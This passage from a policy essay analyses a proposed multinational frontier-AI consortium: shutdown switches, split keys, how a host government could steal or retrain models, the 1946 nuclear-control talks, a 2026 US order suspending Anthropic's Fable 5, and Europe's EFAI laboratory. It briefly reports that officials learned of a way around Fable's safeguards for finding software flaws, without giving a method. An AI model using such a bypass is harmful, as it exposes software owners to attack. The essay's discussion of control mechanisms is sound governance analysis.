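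The consortium could slow this down by restricting the data centre's outgoing connection. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days. This would be a good defence against a hacker in another country, but much less effective against a host whose engineers are in the building and could connect equipment directly to the machines. It would also help to use AI chips, such as the H100, that can keep data encrypted whenever it leaves the chip package. However, this feature mainly protects a cloud company's customers from its staff and other customers, while a government could have months of undisturbed access to the hardware. In 2025, academic teams extracted secret keys from protected server processors by attaching fairly cheap equipment to the memory.

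Retraining would be slower but harder to prevent. If the original run took 100 days on all of the project's machines, the American half could repeat it in about 200. The contractor's engineers would already know the method, and the government could add privately owned chips. The other founders would have as many of the project's machines as the United States, but they probably wouldn't have the people who knew how to use them.

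The safeguards would still rule out a quiet takeover by a few officials, and they might delay an open one by months, giving the allies time to withhold chip-making equipment. But a delay would help less if the stolen model could already do AI research. Even a partial copy of the project's methods might then let the host pull ahead while its allies were discussing sanctions.

The technical literature consists mostly of untested designs. Sastry and colleagues describe multi-party signatures but call the idea speculative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) outlines a multilateral body that would certify compliance through verification hardware built into AI chips, and audit a country when others disputed its record. Members could respond to serious violations with export controls or by cutting the offender off from shared compute. Those penalties would worry a small member much more than they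 would a host with half of the machines on its own soil.

A secret data centre would also be beyond the reach of any switch the consortium had installed in its own buildings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which lists open research questions about stopping dangerous AI development, suggests tracking the location of all AI chips early on and raises the possibility of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. The founders would need measures like these before they could rely on the switches.

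The consortium could instead give every founder a working copy of the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, considers running the model at sites in several countries. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and sell access to it. The United States could still seize its own copy, but it could not deprive other members of theirs. However, a thief would have nine targets, and any founder could strip out the model's safeguards. Members should therefore prefer copies to a split key only if they fear American domination more than theft or misuse.

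### Whether one founder could stop everything

If each leader could use the switches alone, every founder would have a veto over the whole project, and MacAskill's voting rules would matter much less. A small founder could threaten a shutdown in an unrelated trade dispute.

A founder could also trigger a shutdown by mistake, or somebody could steal its credentials and trigger one. If each of nine founders independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a shutdown in one of these ways, the chance of at least one needless shutdown is about 9% a year. If four founders had to act together, it would be roughly one in a million.

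The consortium could let a single founder pause the machines for, say, three days, which should be enough time for the other leaders to find out what had happened, and require four founders to keep them off for longer. Four is a natural threshold because any four founders could already block a major decision under MacAskill's fuller voting rule. Each country would also need a limit on how often it could pause the machines, and the switches should work separately at each site, so that shutting down a seized data centre in Texas would leave the ones in Canada and Japan running.

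MacAskill's draft treaty includes only one of the three safeguards, the rule about location. He may have left out the other two as technical detail, but an American negotiator would be happy to keep them out, and the other founders would then depend on votes they could not enforce.

### What each side could offer or threaten

MacAskill gives several reasons why the United States might accept a joint project. Other countries would share the cost. Foreign researchers would be more willing to help, and some of the best American researchers might accept strict security more readily than in a purely national project. The United States would also get a more secure supply of chips, with priority during shortages, promised minimum deliveries, and help persuading ASML and TSMC to expand. Its partners might agree to sell the most advanced chips only to the project.

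The argument that the United States would save money by sharing costs holds only if it wanted a larger training run anyway. MacAskill wants training runs at least three times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. If a company would spend $1 trillion on a run, the consortium's version would cost $3 trillion, and the American share at 52% would be about $1.6 trillion. The United States would therefore pay more than the whole cost of the smaller run, and would use public money, whereas private investors currently fund training runs.

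The supply chain is more persuasive, because money can't quickly replace it. Cutting it off is also the allies' main threat. They could refuse to supply chip-making equipment, or threaten to supply China instead. They could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects and close their markets to American AI products. MacAskill adds that they might start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", or buy as many chips as they could and offer to use them only in a joint project. At the extreme, some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

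Several of these threats would hurt the countries making them. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources developed in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against the company. Existing machines would also keep producing chips for some time after deliveries stopped. Selling equipment or model weights to China would damage the security of most countries on MacAskill's list, several of which rely on American troops or nuclear weapons for defence.

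MacAskill admits that many of the threats seem unlikely at the moment, but he thinks this could change if governments came to believe that superintelligence was close and that they might lose all their power to whoever built it. He thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously, though he considers it more likely that they will expect AI to matter about as much as electricity.

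He also answers that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. This is probably true of the plan as a whole, but it is a poor defence of the safeguards. Working switches and split keys would be a major concession, because they would let foreign leaders turn off machines on American soil. Washington would most easily accept the terms that restrain it least, so allies who wanted stronger terms would need threats they were prepared to carry out.

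The other founders face a simpler choice. If the United States is going to build AGI anyway, a country that stays out gets no say and perhaps few of the benefits. Even a weak vote would be better, provided that joining didn't require the country to give up something it would need later, such as its own AI developers or its freedom to sell equipment elsewhere.

### The nuclear plans of 1946

Governments have considered joint ownership of a dangerous technology before. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the American government would respond to AI threats, recommends the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report as a guide to planning an international AI project. Dean Acheson chaired the State Department committee that commissioned the report, and David Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote it, including Chester Barnard and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

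The consultants did not believe inspectors could control nuclear plants run by national governments. Making fuel for a power station involves many of the same steps as making material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions, and the government could change its mind later. The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium supplies and run all the plants that could make material for bombs. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. If inspectors found a national enrichment plant, its existence would be a violation, whatever the government said it was for.

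The authority would spread its plants across countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would not gain a monopoly, and it would still need time to produce the material and build the weapons. Other countries could use that time to respond.

MacAskill's rule about data centres rests on much the same idea, but with AI there would be little or no delay, because a stolen model works as soon as somebody runs it. This is probably the most important technical difference between the two cases, and it means spreading out the facilities protects the other members less than it would have in 1946.

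In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a modified plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He insisted that punishment for violators be guaranteed and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the agreement taking effect. Arrangements for control would follow, and the veto would stay.

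The commission adopted a report based on the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and might have rejected any version, so the failure of the talks doesn't show that joint ownership was a bad idea or that better drafting would have saved it.

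The lesson about the order of steps applies well to AI. Under MacAskill's plan, everyone else would stop training the largest models at the start, while a consortium with an American majority built larger ones than ever. Canada or the Netherlands might accept that, but China would be in roughly the position of the Soviet Union in 1946, asked to stop catching up in exchange for promises. Even if Taiwan were not a founder, China would join as a minority investor that the United States could outvote.

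Sastry and colleagues suggest that rival countries could limit their risk by increasing their investments in a joint laboratory gradually. Each country would respond to what the others had done, and could hold back money if it was worried about safety or security. As the investments grew, it would become less likely that any member was hiding a project of similar size. The approach should work best in the early stages, when members have little to lose by trusting one another, and least well just before the laboratory reaches AGI, when the temptation to defect is greatest.

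In 1946, the United States led in nuclear technology and offered to share control of it. The government owned the nuclear programme and could decide what to do with it, whereas American AI belongs to private companies, and there is little sign that the government wants to share control of it. Miotti, who hopes for an international ban, conceded in Persuasion in June 2026 that there was "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

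### The Fable 5 order

That same month, the United States showed how easily it could cut other countries off from American AI models. On 12 June, an export control directive barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

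In its letter, the government did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and that other public models could also find them. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

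The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The week before, it had let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, which the German broadcaster DW describes as American cybersecurity firms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter cited by DW that Anthropic had committed, among other things, to finding and fixing security risks proactively. Lutnick also said that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

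This should worry a consortium because the government needed only to send one letter to a company, without seizing anything. If an American contractor ran the consortium's models, a similar order could forbid it to serve the other founders, even from data centres in Canada or Germany. Split keys and foreign buildings would not help much if the only people who could operate the system were legally forbidden to do so. The founders could exempt the consortium from export controls in the treaty and train enough staff from other countries to run the foreign half without American help. The exemption would last only as long as the treaty, so the staff may matter more.

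The order is weaker evidence of how the United States would treat a partner. It lasted less than three weeks, it interrupted service for Americans too, and the other countries had no agreement with the United States that the order could have broken.

### A frontier project without the United States

In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that the administration had a domestic cybersecurity problem and picked export controls because they were the strongest tool it could use at short notice, without seriously considering the effect on allies. He finds this more alarming than deliberate hostility, because a country can't negotiate its way out of a decision that had nothing to do with it.

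Leicht's argument rests on two premises, that the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else, and that no ally can rely on access to American ones. If both are true, a country that wants to stay sovereign needs its own frontier system, however much it costs. Leicht doesn't claim to know that they are true. He still thinks the best outcome would be for allies to build bargaining power and secure access to American AI through agreements, but he sees growing evidence for the bad case.

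No middle power could pay for such a project alone, so he looks for a coalition of democracies. Europe has the money and industry but no frontier laboratory and too little compute. Canada and Britain have technical talent, Japan and South Korea are important to the chip supply chain, and Australia, Canada and Norway could host data centres. He thinks the most likely members at short notice are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea probably could not be relied on to join, because they have ties to the United States and need its protection.

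MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition first and then bargain with the United States together. If Leicht is right, three of the eight countries MacAskill has in mind might not take part, including Japan and South Korea, which are on the list because of their chip industries. Even with ASML, the coalition's threat to cut off supplies would then be much weaker.

Leicht also expects the United States to offer individual members deals to leave. It might promise Britain, for example, large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. To prevent defections, he would have members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance. That would strengthen the coalition but make governments more hesitant to join, since they would give up the option of a better deal with Washington.

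He says that some readers will treat his essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea could never work. The second reading seems more plausible for now. A coalition without the United States would also solve a different problem from MacAskill's. It would give the middle powers AI that the US couldn't switch off, but add another competitor to the race that a joint monopoly is supposed to end.

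### What governments agreed to in late 2026

Governments made several agreements about AI in the autumn of 2026, most of them about rules and warnings.

In September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the dialogue to reduce misunderstandings, keep human judgement in control, and establish shared methods for testing advanced models and a direct line for reporting serious incidents.

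When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The talks therefore show that rivals can agree on narrow rules that require little of them, but they don't suggest that either would let the other into its laboratories.

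Smaller powers have gone further in calling for oversight. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. In November, Canada, France, the Netherlands and a few other countries endorsed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised some independent testing and early warnings of dangerous incidents. The declaration isn't binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed it.

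Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for global cooperation on the pace of AI development, and the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. Neither his proposal nor the accord would give foreign governments a vote on American training runs.

Canada has come closer to sharing computers by joining the EU's EuroHPC, which lets its researchers and start-ups apply for time on European supercomputers. Leicht, quoted in Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, called pooled compute one of the most obvious short-term steps for middle powers, but said that Canada and Europe would still depend on the much larger clusters in the United States. Canada is also backing a national company. The Canadian government announced a $1.6 billion investment in the AI developer Cohere, according to Global News'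 *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*

The clearest case of governments backing a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched on 2 December with the support of the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes plans for a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for investors and needs too much computing power for universities. At the same summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year and that Europe should invest where its dependence was riskiest, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Restrictions like the Fable 5 order therefore seem to be part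 of the motive.

The governments would pool their computing time in a public consortium, which would own the laboratory. The laboratory would hire researchers, choose the projects and divide the compute among them. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, an advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs would help choose the leadership, the first areas of research and the rules for allocating public resources. This is fairly close to CERN's division of labour, in which scientists choose projects and governments provide the resources. The founders have not yet said under what terms the laboratory would publish its results or model weights.

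EFAI is very small by the standards of frontier AI. The founders expect to raise more than 1 billion euros for the first phase, including 800 million over five years from private partners. Part of that will be computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The Centre for Future Generations thought a competitive laboratory would need 30 to 35 billion euros in three years.

The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year of computing time on GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use. That is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running all year. If they were as fast as H100s, they could do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for training Claude Opus 4. The largest data centre of May 2026 could do the same work in five and a half days.

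The laboratory will study models of the physical world, new training methods, and simulation. It isn't meant to compete with the leading American companies on their current methods. Six months before the launch, Leicht complained that European institutions turn grand ambitions into underfunded basic research that would produce results only after the United States had deployed superintelligence. EFAI fits that description fairly well, though it could still be worth the money if one of the new approaches succeeds.

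It also has the American chip designer AMD among its founding partners, so American export controls could affect it too. The founders still have to set up the consortium, choose a director and reserve the computing time. They plan to announce more contributors in the second quarter of 2027, when the laboratory is due to start work.
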